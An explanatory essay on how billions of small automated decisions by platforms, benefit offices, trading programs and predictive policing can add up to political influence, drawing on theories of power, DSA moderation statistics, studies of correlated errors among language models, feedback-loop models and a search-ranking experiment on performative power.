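# How Automated Decisions Add Up to Political Power, Compared with Democratic Government

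## What are automated decisions, political power and democratic government?

Automated decisions are choices about a person, a message or a transaction that software makes and a human at most confirms. Online platforms use them to rank what people see, government offices use them to sort claims, and financial firms use them to buy and sell. Few of these decisions are political on their own, but political theorists, social scientists and regulators ask whether billions of them together change what people believe, who takes part in politics and what governments can do. They also ask how any such influence compares with that of laws and elections.

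Automated decisions are part of an ordinary weekday in a European city. At breakfast, a woman opens a social media app, and its ranking system puts a cooking contest clip above a local report on a planned hospital closure. In the morning, software at the benefits office compares her neighbour's housing claim with thousands of earlier ones and flags it for a check, which delays the payment by three weeks. In the afternoon, a pension fund's trading program sells some government bonds because their price has been swinging more than the fund's risk limits allow.

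Citizens argue at elections about hospitals, benefits and the state's borrowing costs, and each of these three choices bears slightly on one of those issues. But none of the choices looks political. The ranking system estimates what the woman is likely to watch, and it would score a party's campaign video the same way. The flag concerns one file, which an official may clear tomorrow. The bond sale is routine business for a fund that holds a tiny share of the national debt. Nobody involved wanted a political result, and by the evening nobody could point to one.

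### What counts as an automated decision

Automation comes in degrees. A program that refuses every benefit claim above a set income applies a rule somebody wrote, and anyone with the rule book can check the result by hand. The flag on the housing claim more likely comes from a score, produced by a model that has learned from past cases which combinations of facts tend to go with error or fraud. Officials choose the score that triggers a check, but nobody wrote the rule that links a claimant's details to the score.

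With AI agents, the operator sets a goal and the software works out the steps. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat this as a sliding scale and name four properties that move a system along it:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on the method;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions take effect with no human in between;
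- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if its designers had built it for one measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its choices depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and decides which ones matter. A more agentic system takes the topic and does all of that itself. Such systems were not in wide public use when Chan and colleagues wrote, but by late 2026 they are ordinary commercial products. However, how independently a system runs is a poor guide to how much it affects. A factory robot may run unattended for weeks and affect only the product in front of it, while a crude income rule can stop payments to a whole city.

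It makes sense to count some decisions as automated even when a human confirms them. Chan and colleagues describe automated decision-making as the use of algorithms to decide or to enact policies without human intervention, which, read literally, would exclude any office where an official signs every letter. But an official who has two minutes per file, sees little besides the score and almost never departs from it adds very little to the decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The distinction depends on whether the human has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, and sometimes does.

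It is also unclear whether putting one post above another is a "decision". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addresses this in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which covers the EU's platform law (the Digital Services Act, or DSA) and its data protection law (the GDPR). The guidelines say that showing someone particular content through a recommender system may be a decision in the legal sense, notably when the consequences for that person are serious. The legal test concerns effects on individuals, but a study of political influence needs a broader definition, because a ranking that matters little to each reader may still matter across ten million of them.

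### What counts as political power

Political scientists have argued for decades about what power is, and their answers determine what to look for in a ranking system or a benefits office. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) gives the simplest definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. On this view, researchers find power by studying open disagreements and seeing who wins. Dahl did this for New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He followed disputes over urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and found that different people tended to win in different fields.

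Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses disputes that never start, because people also exercise power when they keep an awkward question off the agenda. Matthew Crenson gave an example in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana had filthy air. East Chicago acted against it in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company hardly needed to lobby, since its reputation was enough to keep local politicians quiet. Anyone counting contested votes on clean air in Gary during those years would have found very few.

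Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the surest way to avoid a conflict is to shape what people want, so that they have no grievance to raise. One of his examples is the Indian caste system, where people at the bottom might seem to accept their rank. But an observer who says that people would want something else under other conditions may be attributing his own wishes to them. Lukes's answer was to watch what people do when the pressure on them eases. When they had the chance, some members of the lowest castes converted to religions that promised them equality, which suggests that they had never fully accepted their rank.

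All three accounts apply to software, but each is harder to prove than the last. Researchers could conceivably check whether a council vote would have gone the other way if a feed had ranked the news differently. It is harder to show that the hospital closure never became an issue because too few people saw the report, and harder still to show that years of recommendations changed what people hope for from a hospital. Political power here means the ability to change collective decisions, which questions come up for decision, or people's means of taking part. The last part of this definition covers the neighbour, who may conclude from her dealings with the benefits office that she should avoid the state.

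Dahl and his critics mostly look for a person who holds power and could have acted differently. With automated decisions there is often no such person, so the idea of structural power is useful. Structural power is influence that comes from a position in a system and works without anyone giving an instruction, as when a finance minister trims a budget because investors might sell. A platform where half a country's people get their news has this kind of position, whatever its managers intend.

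The legal philosopher John Danaher set out an early version of the worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy", a term he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh, means a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions and so structure and constrain what people in the system can do. Danaher adapts an older argument against rule by experts, which holds that for a public decision to be legitimate, the people subject to it must be able to follow the procedure and take part in it, even if the results are good. Algorithms may well improve the results, but as officials come to rely on them, fewer people can follow how decisions are made, and the better the algorithms perform, the weaker the case for giving them up looks. Danaher doubted that societies would resist this trend or that remedies such as more transparency would fully solve the problem.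 His argument is about public decision-making, so it applies much better to the flagged benefit claim than to the feed or the bond sale, where private firms decide and nobody expected a public procedure.

### Deliberate governance

Deliberate governance means decisions taken knowingly by elected bodies, voters, courts or officials who can be held to account for them. For this comparison, five features set it apart. The people who decide have a mandate from an election or a law. They give their reasons in public. Others can contest the decision in parliament, in the press or before a judge. A later majority can revise it. Voters, or the representatives they elect, can remove the people responsible from office.

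Real governments routinely fall short of this. Ministers bury reasons in annexes, and some judges sit for life. The features are still a useful yardstick, though they do not simply separate humans from machines. When a parliament debates and passes an income limit for housing benefit and an office uses software to apply it, the governance is deliberate even though the decisions are automated.

Platforms' decisions have some of the features of democratic government, partly because legislators imposed them. Under the DSA, a platform that restricts a user's content must tell the user why, and the user can challenge the restriction. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that nearly 50 million moderation decisions have been overturned thanks to the Act. The EDPB also wants platforms that offer a feed without profiling to present it on equal terms and to honour the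 user's choice. These measures let individuals challenge single decisions or opt out, but they give the public no say over the ranking model that everyone else still uses and no way to dismiss the people who run it.

### Cumulative effects and seizures of power

Some political uses of AI are planned, such as a general using it to track opponents and direct drones, or a party flooding an election with fabricated videos. Investigators can find the orders, contracts and messages that such plans leave behind. Much of the writing on AI and democracy is about acts of this kind. For instance, *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) discusses deepfakes and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used people's online data to profile voters. The paper also discusses a less deliberate influence, the way the infrastructure and algorithms of large private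 companies determine what information people see and in what order.

The cumulative effect of many automated decisions belongs with gradual drift rather than the deliberate seizure of power. A platform tries to keep its users watching, a benefits office to pay fewer false claims, and a fund to stay within its risk limits. If politics shifts as a result, there is no conspirator to arrest or single act to forbid. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, is the long-run form of this concern. The boundary between drift and seizure is not sharp, since the owner of a ranking system built to sell advertising can change it overnight to favour a candidate. But evidence for one danger is not necessarily evidence for the other, and a society well defended against coups could still undergo a large, gradual shift in power.

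### Billions of decisions and a few dozen laws

The EU keeps what is probably the best public count of automated decisions. Platforms must send the European Commission a copy of each statement of reasons, the notice that tells a user why the platform restricted something. In early September 2026, the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The rolling total changes quickly. It was 3.05 billion when the newest entries dated from 19 July and 3.74 billion when they dated from 26 August.

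Parliaments make far fewer decisions. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that in its 2019–2024 term the European Parliament dealt with 415 files under the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's main way of making law, or about 83 a year. At the September rate, platforms make about 93 million moderation decisions in the EU for each of those laws. For the United States Congress, the National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws from the 2025 session, and its *Public Laws* lists 77 from the 2026 session up to 23 November.

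These figures do not show that software governs tens of millions of times more than parliaments do. One of several reasons is that many of the entries appear to concern routine product listings. After a catch-all category for breaches of platforms' own terms, the violations that platforms report most often are unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a post on Maynard's personal blog, traces the large majority of all entries to Google Shopping, and almost all of those to product listings that did not belong there. A blog is weak evidence for an exact share, but official figures suggest the same pattern. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of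 2025, about a sixth of the September 2026 total for all platforms.

The automated share is less reliable than the total. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the reports that the same companies publish about themselves. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all its decisions as free of automation but made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn also reported far more automation in their own reports than in the database. Most of these mismatches show too little automation in the database, so its labels probably understate automation on social media. The effect on the overall 43% depends largely on how the big marketplaces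 label their delistings. The Commission has not settled the matter either. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records that inconsistencies between the two reporting systems were on the agenda on 2 December 2026.

Laws are also poor units to count, because they vary so much in size. The 77 American laws include a two-page act about a congressional time capsule and a 567-page appropriations act, which makes up half the session's printed output. A law's length doesn't reliably show its importance either, since a one-page act extended the government's powers under Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

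A more serious problem with comparing the number of laws and moderation decisions is that a law is a rule, while a moderation decision applies one. It would be fairer to compare the 21 million restrictions a day with the tax assessments, parking fines and benefit letters that public offices send out, and to compare laws with platforms' policies or the models behind their feeds, of which there are few. The database also records only restrictions on content that a platform considers illegal or contrary to its terms. If engineers changed the weights of a feed so that local news ranked below cooking clips for everyone in the country, no user would receive a statement of reasons and the count would stay the same.

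## How can many small decisions add up to political influence?

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn published an essay called *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, prompted by the end of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Trains were the one dependable way in and out of the town in bad weather, and residents liked having them. On most days, though, a car, bus or plane was quicker or cheaper, so too few people bought tickets and the railway withdrew the service. Every traveller had chosen sensibly for each trip, but nobody had asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway.

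Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes the general form of Kahn's argument. If a hundred customers each pick an option and the market combines their choices into one large result, the same customers might have voted against that result if asked about it directly. Many combined results suit everyone well enough. Kahn claims only that people can choose each part freely without having wanted the whole.

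Likewise, the woman who watches a cooking clip at breakfast is choosing only the clip, not a town in which few people have heard that the hospital is closing. But the travellers in Ithaca each decided for their own reasons, whereas a single ranking model may pick the clips for millions of people. How much this difference matters depends partly on the numbers involved.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each automated decision pushes some political outcome, such as support for a new tax, slightly up or down. Let m be the average push and s² the variance of the pushes, which measures how widely they scatter around that average. Let r be the correlation between any two decisions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For N decisions, the expected total push is Nm, and its variance is Ns²(1 + (N − 1)r).

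In the variance formula, each of the N decisions contributes its own variance, s², and each of its pairings with the N − 1 other decisions contributes rs². With a million decisions, there are about a million times as many pairings as decisions, so even a tiny correlation can add more to the total variance than the decisions' own variances do.

Each row of the table covers a million decisions with s = 1 and a slight average lean, m = 0.01, so the lean adds up to 10,000. The last column assumes the totals follow a bell curve.

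| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the total | Size of the lean in standard deviations | Chance that the total goes the way of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | about 10,000 | about 1 | 84% |
| 0.01 | about 100,000 | 0.1 | 54% |

When the decisions are independent, the random pushes nearly all cancel, so a lean a hundredth the size of a typical push determines the direction of the total practically every time and gives steady influence in that direction. At a correlation of 0.01, the total is much larger, typically around 100,000 one way or the other, but the same lean barely affects its direction, which nobody can predict.

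The formula simplifies by adding the pushes together. The tenth video about a tax probably influences a viewer less than the first, and people who saw none of the videos may hear about them from friends (experimenters call this a spillover). Feedback loops and thresholds can also make the total differ from the sum.

### A shared lean

Decisions lean the same way when they share an objective or data. A feed that ranks posts by expected watching time will tend to place dull subjects, such as hospital budgets, lower. This can happen without anyone intending it, and no one would find it by looking at a few posts. With the numbers in the table, an auditor would have to examine about 40,000 independent decisions to distinguish the lean clearly from chance.

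Software from rival companies can also be biased in the same direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probability of 568 events that people on the website Metaculus had already forecast. All three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. The mean of their estimates was still about 11 points too high, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the sources share. These models date from 2024, and later ones may be less biased or biased differently.

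### Monoculture

Decisions also become correlated when organisations buy the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call this algorithmic monoculture and show that it can do harm even if the software is better than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list. If both use the vendor, the second firm gets the vendor's second choice, and a mistake in the ranking can spoil both hires. If the second firm does its own ranking, it may spot a good candidate whom the vendor underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level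 of vendor accuracy at which each firm does best to use the vendor whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if they both used their own less accurate rankings. This is the same problem that Kahn described with train tickets.

In a later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, of the earlier paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that the damage is limited under one condition. They allow any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice, and prove that firms pursuing their own interests still achieve at least half of the best possible total, which they consider reassuring. The proof requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. If advice can violate this condition by any amount, there is no limit on the loss. This matters for politics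 because a strong shared bias against some group or subject may well violate the condition.

These two papers measure firms' losses, but the people the software judges face a different problem. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can try another, but that won't help if the other employer's software makes the same mistake. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this "outcome homogenization", meaning that the same individuals or groups get the bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. The paper's measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three should wrongly refuse the same 0.1%. If all three actually wrongly refuse the same 1%, the measure is 10.

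Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of simple models on credit and census data, either giving every model the same records or giving each its own random batch. Sharing records usually, but not always, increased the number of people whom every model misjudged. Average error rates were nearly the same either way, so a regulator who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed this effect. On the census data, the overlap in errors was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so the usual audits, which compare groups, could miss much of it.

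Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. On image tasks, the failures of models built on a common base overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Monoculture can therefore raise the risk of homogenized outcomes, but does not do so reliably. The evidence also comes entirely from benchmark data. In public administration, the equivalent would be a tax office and a job centre that buy risk scores from the same vendor as the housing benefit office, and so repeat that office's mistake about the same claimant.

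### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies make many of the same errors, so using several vendors is a weaker remedy than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

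Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly assigned model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the gap is legitimate, because all 20 firms were filling the same job and would have had good reason to reject the same unsuitable applicants.

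The variance formula also implies that N correlated opinions carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Human annotators' errors also overlap, but less. On the same measure, they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

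Other tests also found that models' errors are correlated. Spiro's three forecasting models had an error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 for numerical estimates by different small models, which makes 30 estimates worth only 1.65 independent ones. Legal questions are closer to what public offices do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

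Pairwise correlations can understate how often a group of models all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share expected from their pairwise correlations. The exact ratio is uncertain because that 5.2% is only 17 problems.

Some of the agreement between models comes from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Faulty questions don't explain all of the agreement, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that removing suspect questions changed the average error by only about 5%.

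These correlations don't belong in the table above, because they compare different models on the same question, while the table's r compares decisions about different people, which a single model may have made. A model's errors on two unrelated files may be almost independent on an ordinary day, but its errors can all shift together when the vendor updates it. The measurements support only the narrower claim that a choice of vendors gives much less protection than the number of vendors suggests.

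### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the results of earlier decisions become inputs to later ones, so a small difference can grow without any further push. The best worked example concerns software that tells police where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent such a program as an urn of coloured balls. There are two areas, A and B, and one police officer. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for a recorded crime in B. Every day has the same steps:

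1. The program draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the area that matches its colour.
2. The officer comes across a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the program returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. If not, it only returns the ball.
4. The next day's draw uses the new contents of the urn.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, patrols settle at a random split rather than half and half. The split depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. The program cannot detect that the areas are alike, because the officer records nothing in the area he is not visiting.

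If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, even though a fair split would give it only about 52%. While the urn is balanced, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains, which is the right ratio. But the extra balls raise B's share of the next patrols, so B then gains more than 11 balls for every 10 that A gains, and the gap keeps widening.

Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods. Dividing patrols in proportion to those estimates would have sent 56.7% of them to one neighbourhood, but in the urn simulation all patrols ended up going there. Letting old records expire made no difference.

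Police records also include crimes that residents report, which in the model do not depend on where the patrols go. These reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. If reports and patrol findings count equally, and the true rates are 10% in area A and 11% in the other area, the paper's formula gives area A 46.4% of patrols, where 47.6% would be correct. An independent source of data can therefore reduce a runaway loop to a small error, at least when the true rates are close. However, when Ensign and colleagues simulated the use of the commercial program PredPol, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many residents' reports.

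They propose discarding some of the evidence. If the officer goes to an area 90% of the time, the program should ignore 90% of the crimes he finds there. With this correction, both the urn and PredPol moved towards the true rates. The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate wherever they are, which Ensign and colleagues accept is a generous assumption. The loop matters politically because councillors and voters argue about budgets and about which neighbourhoods are dangerous using crime records that partly reflect where the police went before.

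Online recommendations have similar loops, since the software learns from behaviour that it has already influenced. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started with the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated a shop that keeps retraining its recommender on new purchases. In the simulation, individual customers bought a wider range of items, but customers as a whole concentrated their spending on fewer items. The simulation cannot establish whether news feeds work the same way, but if they do, readers could find their own feeds more varied while public attention narrowed to a few stories.

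### Thresholds

Political systems often turn a small difference into a large one. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won.

In most contests, however, the same push would change nothing. In a 600-seat parliament where a party's margins are spread evenly between a ten-point defeat and a ten-point victory, adding a tenth of a point to its margin everywhere would win it about three more seats and leave the winner unchanged in the rest. How much three seats matter depends on how close the parliament is to changing hands, so the same push can decide one election and barely affect the next. Small pushes can also matter wherever else an outcome depends on a threshold. Petitions need a minimum number of signatures, small parties in many countries need a minimum share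 of the vote, and editors drop stories that too few people read.

Thresholds also make correlated decisions more important. A platform with no overall bias towards any party could tip a close election if an update to its ranking model happened to shift many feeds towards the same party in the week of the vote. Over many elections such accidents might favour each side equally often, but they could still change the result of any one election.

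### When small effects fail to add up

Most small pushes probably never add up to political influence. One reason is that errors cancel, as in the first row of the table. This requires the average lean to be close to zero and the decisions to be very nearly independent. With a million decisions, a correlation of one in a million raises the standard deviation only from 1,000 to about 1,400, but a correlation of one in ten thousand raises it tenfold. Errors from the details of a single file, such as a misread date, can meet both conditions, but errors from a shared model or objective usually cannot.

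People also adapt by learning to distrust or ignore a source that has misled them. Spiro tested whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and Spiro found no clear influence of the models after accounting for that. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence of no effect. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually well placed to resist such influence, because they are skilled and the site scores their forecasts once the answer is known. Voters rarely get that kind of feedback, and people can adapt only if they find out that they were wrong and have another source to turn to.

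Some simulations of feeds are reassuring too. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) models a feed that learns from what users watch, while users' opinions shift with what they see. A population that started neutral tended to polarise, but one that was already polarised did not become more so. When the feed offered many different viewpoints, opinions hardly moved, and viral posts that reached everyone reduced polarisation. The strength of a loop therefore depends on users' initial opinions and the content the feed offers.

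A rival feed, a newspaper or a party's canvassers can offset a feed's lean if they reach the same people and lean differently. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms have a reason to differ, because a firm prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. That incentive disappears once the shared ranking is sufficiently more accurate. Competition also doesn't help when rivals have the same objective. If every platform earns money from the time people spend watching, competing harder for viewers could strengthen the lean against dull subjects.

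Finally, effects fade. If a push loses half its effect every week, a platform that pushes every week builds up no more than two weeks' worth of influence, however long it continues. If the push loses a tenth a week, the limit is ten weeks' worth. Fading keeps the total small when people forget quickly compared with how often the platform pushes, and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. It doesn't when the effect remains after its cause has gone (hysteresis), or when a vote takes place before the effect has faded. For example, voters may forget a misleading video within a month, but a government elected in that month stays in office for years.

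## How can the political influence of an algorithm be measured?

Measuring an algorithm's influence means comparing what happened with what would have happened under some alternative, and the result can depend heavily on which alternative is used. Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly delays 300 claims a year. Compared with paying every claim unchecked, the software adds 300 delays. Compared with officials who choose files by hunch and would wrongly delay 250, it adds only 50. But if the officials would have delayed entirely different people's claims, using the software changes the outcome for 550 claimants, even though the total rises by only 50. The increase of 50 matters more for how many people lose trust in the state, while the 550 changed outcomes matter more for which people do.

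With a news feed, "no algorithm" usually means showing posts in chronological order, which is also a rule and favours accounts that post often. Another alternative is a newspaper editor, who would probably have put the hospital closure above the cooking contest. A third is the same feed with different weights, which is the kind of change a regulator could order. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying realistic changes like this, partly because it is hard to say what a world without social media would look like.

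An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. Two studies of "the effect of social media" can disagree simply because their estimands differ. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) shows this for the debate about teenagers' mental health. In most trials, researchers ask current users to quit for a few weeks while their friends carry on, whereas the public debate is about people who joined and stayed for years along with nearly everyone they knew. The same distinctions apply to politics.

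Felton defines the last of these differences formally. Let Y be a person's outcome, such as a score for trust in parliament. The local effect is Y when only that person receives the treatment, minus Y when nobody does, averaged over the population. The global effect is Y when everyone receives it, minus Y when nobody does, averaged in the same way. The two are equal only if treating other people as well makes no difference to Y on average.

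### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. They had competition regulators in mind, who find it hard to define a market when a service is free and connects several kinds of user. The definition is:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

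- U is the population, such as everyone in one country who uses the app, |U| is its size, and the sum runs over every person u in it.
- z(u) is the data of interest about person u as things stand, such as weekly minutes of local news watched.
- F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as all the ranking models it could deploy, and f is one of them.
- z_f(u) is what the same data would be if the firm took action f.
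- dist is a measure of distance, which here could be the difference in minutes, ignoring its sign.
- E is the expected value, which averages over chance.
- sup is the supremum, which is in effect the largest value that any of the actions would produce.

A firm might have three possible updates, which would change people's viewing time by an average of 2, 5 and 9 minutes. Its performative power is then 9 minutes, even if it never makes the third update. The measure therefore fits Dahl's definition of power, which concerns what A can get B to do.

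Performative power can be large without any net political effect, because it measures how far each user's behavior moves and ignores the direction. If an update leads half the users to watch ten more minutes of local news and the other half to watch ten fewer, the average distance is ten minutes, but total viewing stays the same. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power is not the same as harm, and that inferring harm from power requires further argument.

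An experiment normally tests one action, and the supremum over all actions is at least as large as that action's effect. Apart from sampling error, a single experiment therefore gives a lower bound. The bound may also be low because most experiments report the change in an average, which can be smaller than the average size of the individual changes when increases and decreases cancel out, as with the ten minutes above.

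Hardt and colleagues obtained one such bound from an existing study of search advertising. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second raised its clicks by 0.0048 per view, about 21% of the second slot's normal rate. To apply this to a whole population, they had to assume that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks. The assumption is reasonable for adverts but doubtful for political news, which people discuss and pass on.

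Hardt and colleagues use a theoretical model to show how alternatives limit a firm's power. In the model, people adapt to the algorithm to get a good result, as when video makers shorten their videos so that a platform will recommend them. They put in only as much effort as the result is worth to them beyond their next best option. If a recommendation is worth 10 units to a video maker and the best outside option is worth 7, the platform can get at most 3 units of effort from that person. If the outside option is equally good, even a monopolist has no power. In a version with two firms that offer perfect substitutes, competition reduces each firm's power to zero. Personalisation increases a firm's power, because the firm can push each person to their own limit.

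These results may not carry over well to politics. People leave a platform when it serves them badly enough, but a user who enjoys cooking clips has little reason to leave when the feed stops showing local news. The measure also covers only one firm at a time. Fifty small platforms could each have very little performative power and still shift public attention together if they all favored the same kind of content. Hardt and colleagues show that firms with little power individually would jointly have a monopolist's power if they colluded. Firms that share a model or an objective could have nearly as much power without colluding.

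A platform's own records are a poor guide to its power, even if it publishes them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why. When a model predicts that someone will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. A platform can therefore predict accurately either by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it predicted. Repeated retraining can settle at a point where the model keeps fitting the data it generates. Data from that point can't show what people would have watched under another model, so finding out requires changing what the platform displays.

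### The search experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this without Google's cooperation by writing a Chrome extension, which 85 people installed. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. It might leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide the adverts and shopping boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click, but not the search terms or the websites visited. From September 2023 to January 2024, it gathered data on about 57,000 searches, nearly all on Google.

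Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it traded places with the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give this fall as 42% in their introduction and 44% in their detailed results. The first result lost more than half its clicks when it moved down two places. On pages with a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data, a result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and also had to compete with adverts and boxes. If z in the definition is whether a person clicks on the result that Google ranks first, Google's performative power is at least 0.19.

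The result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there, so both relevance and position affected what people clicked.

To find how much of a website's traffic a search engine controls, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiply the share of clicks the site would lose if the results were rearranged by the share of visits this applies to. In their example, a price-comparison site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those come while it is in the top two results. If rearranging the results would remove about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The same calculation would work for a local newspaper, though its readers may rely less on search.

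A lost click affects a vote only if reading the report would have changed how the person voted. Suppose a report on the hospital closure loses 19 readers per 100 searches when it moves down one place. If one in twenty of those readers would have changed their mind about the closure, and one in ten of those would have voted differently, the move affects about one vote per 1,000 searches. The experiment measured only the loss of readers, and for searches of every kind. Because the extension never stored search terms, nobody can tell how many of the searches were political, or whether people treat political results differently. People who click on another report about the hospital instead may also learn much the same from it.

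The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to the public. But in its competition case about Google Shopping, the European Commission reported a fall of similar size in Britain when a result dropped two places. The experiment is good evidence that a search engine can change which sources people read, and early testers gave no sign of noticing the changes. This matters for the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described, which is control over what questions come up at all.

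### From individuals to a society

Even if researchers measured an algorithm's effect on each person's vote, adding up these effects could give the wrong answer for the country as a whole. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give four reasons, all of which arise because people and algorithms respond to one another.

Some outcomes are collective, meaning they arise from relations between people. Polarisation, for example, depends on how the supporters of different parties feel about each other. A hospital closure becomes a political issue when enough people know that others care about it. More local news might therefore start a campaign if the whole town gets it, but not if only one resident does.

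Hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause is removed, is a particular problem for trials that ask people to stop using something. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by taking it away from long-term users for a week. The users would remain about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Political views that formed over years of scrolling may be just as slow to fade. In an experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed had a detectable effect, but switching it off did not.

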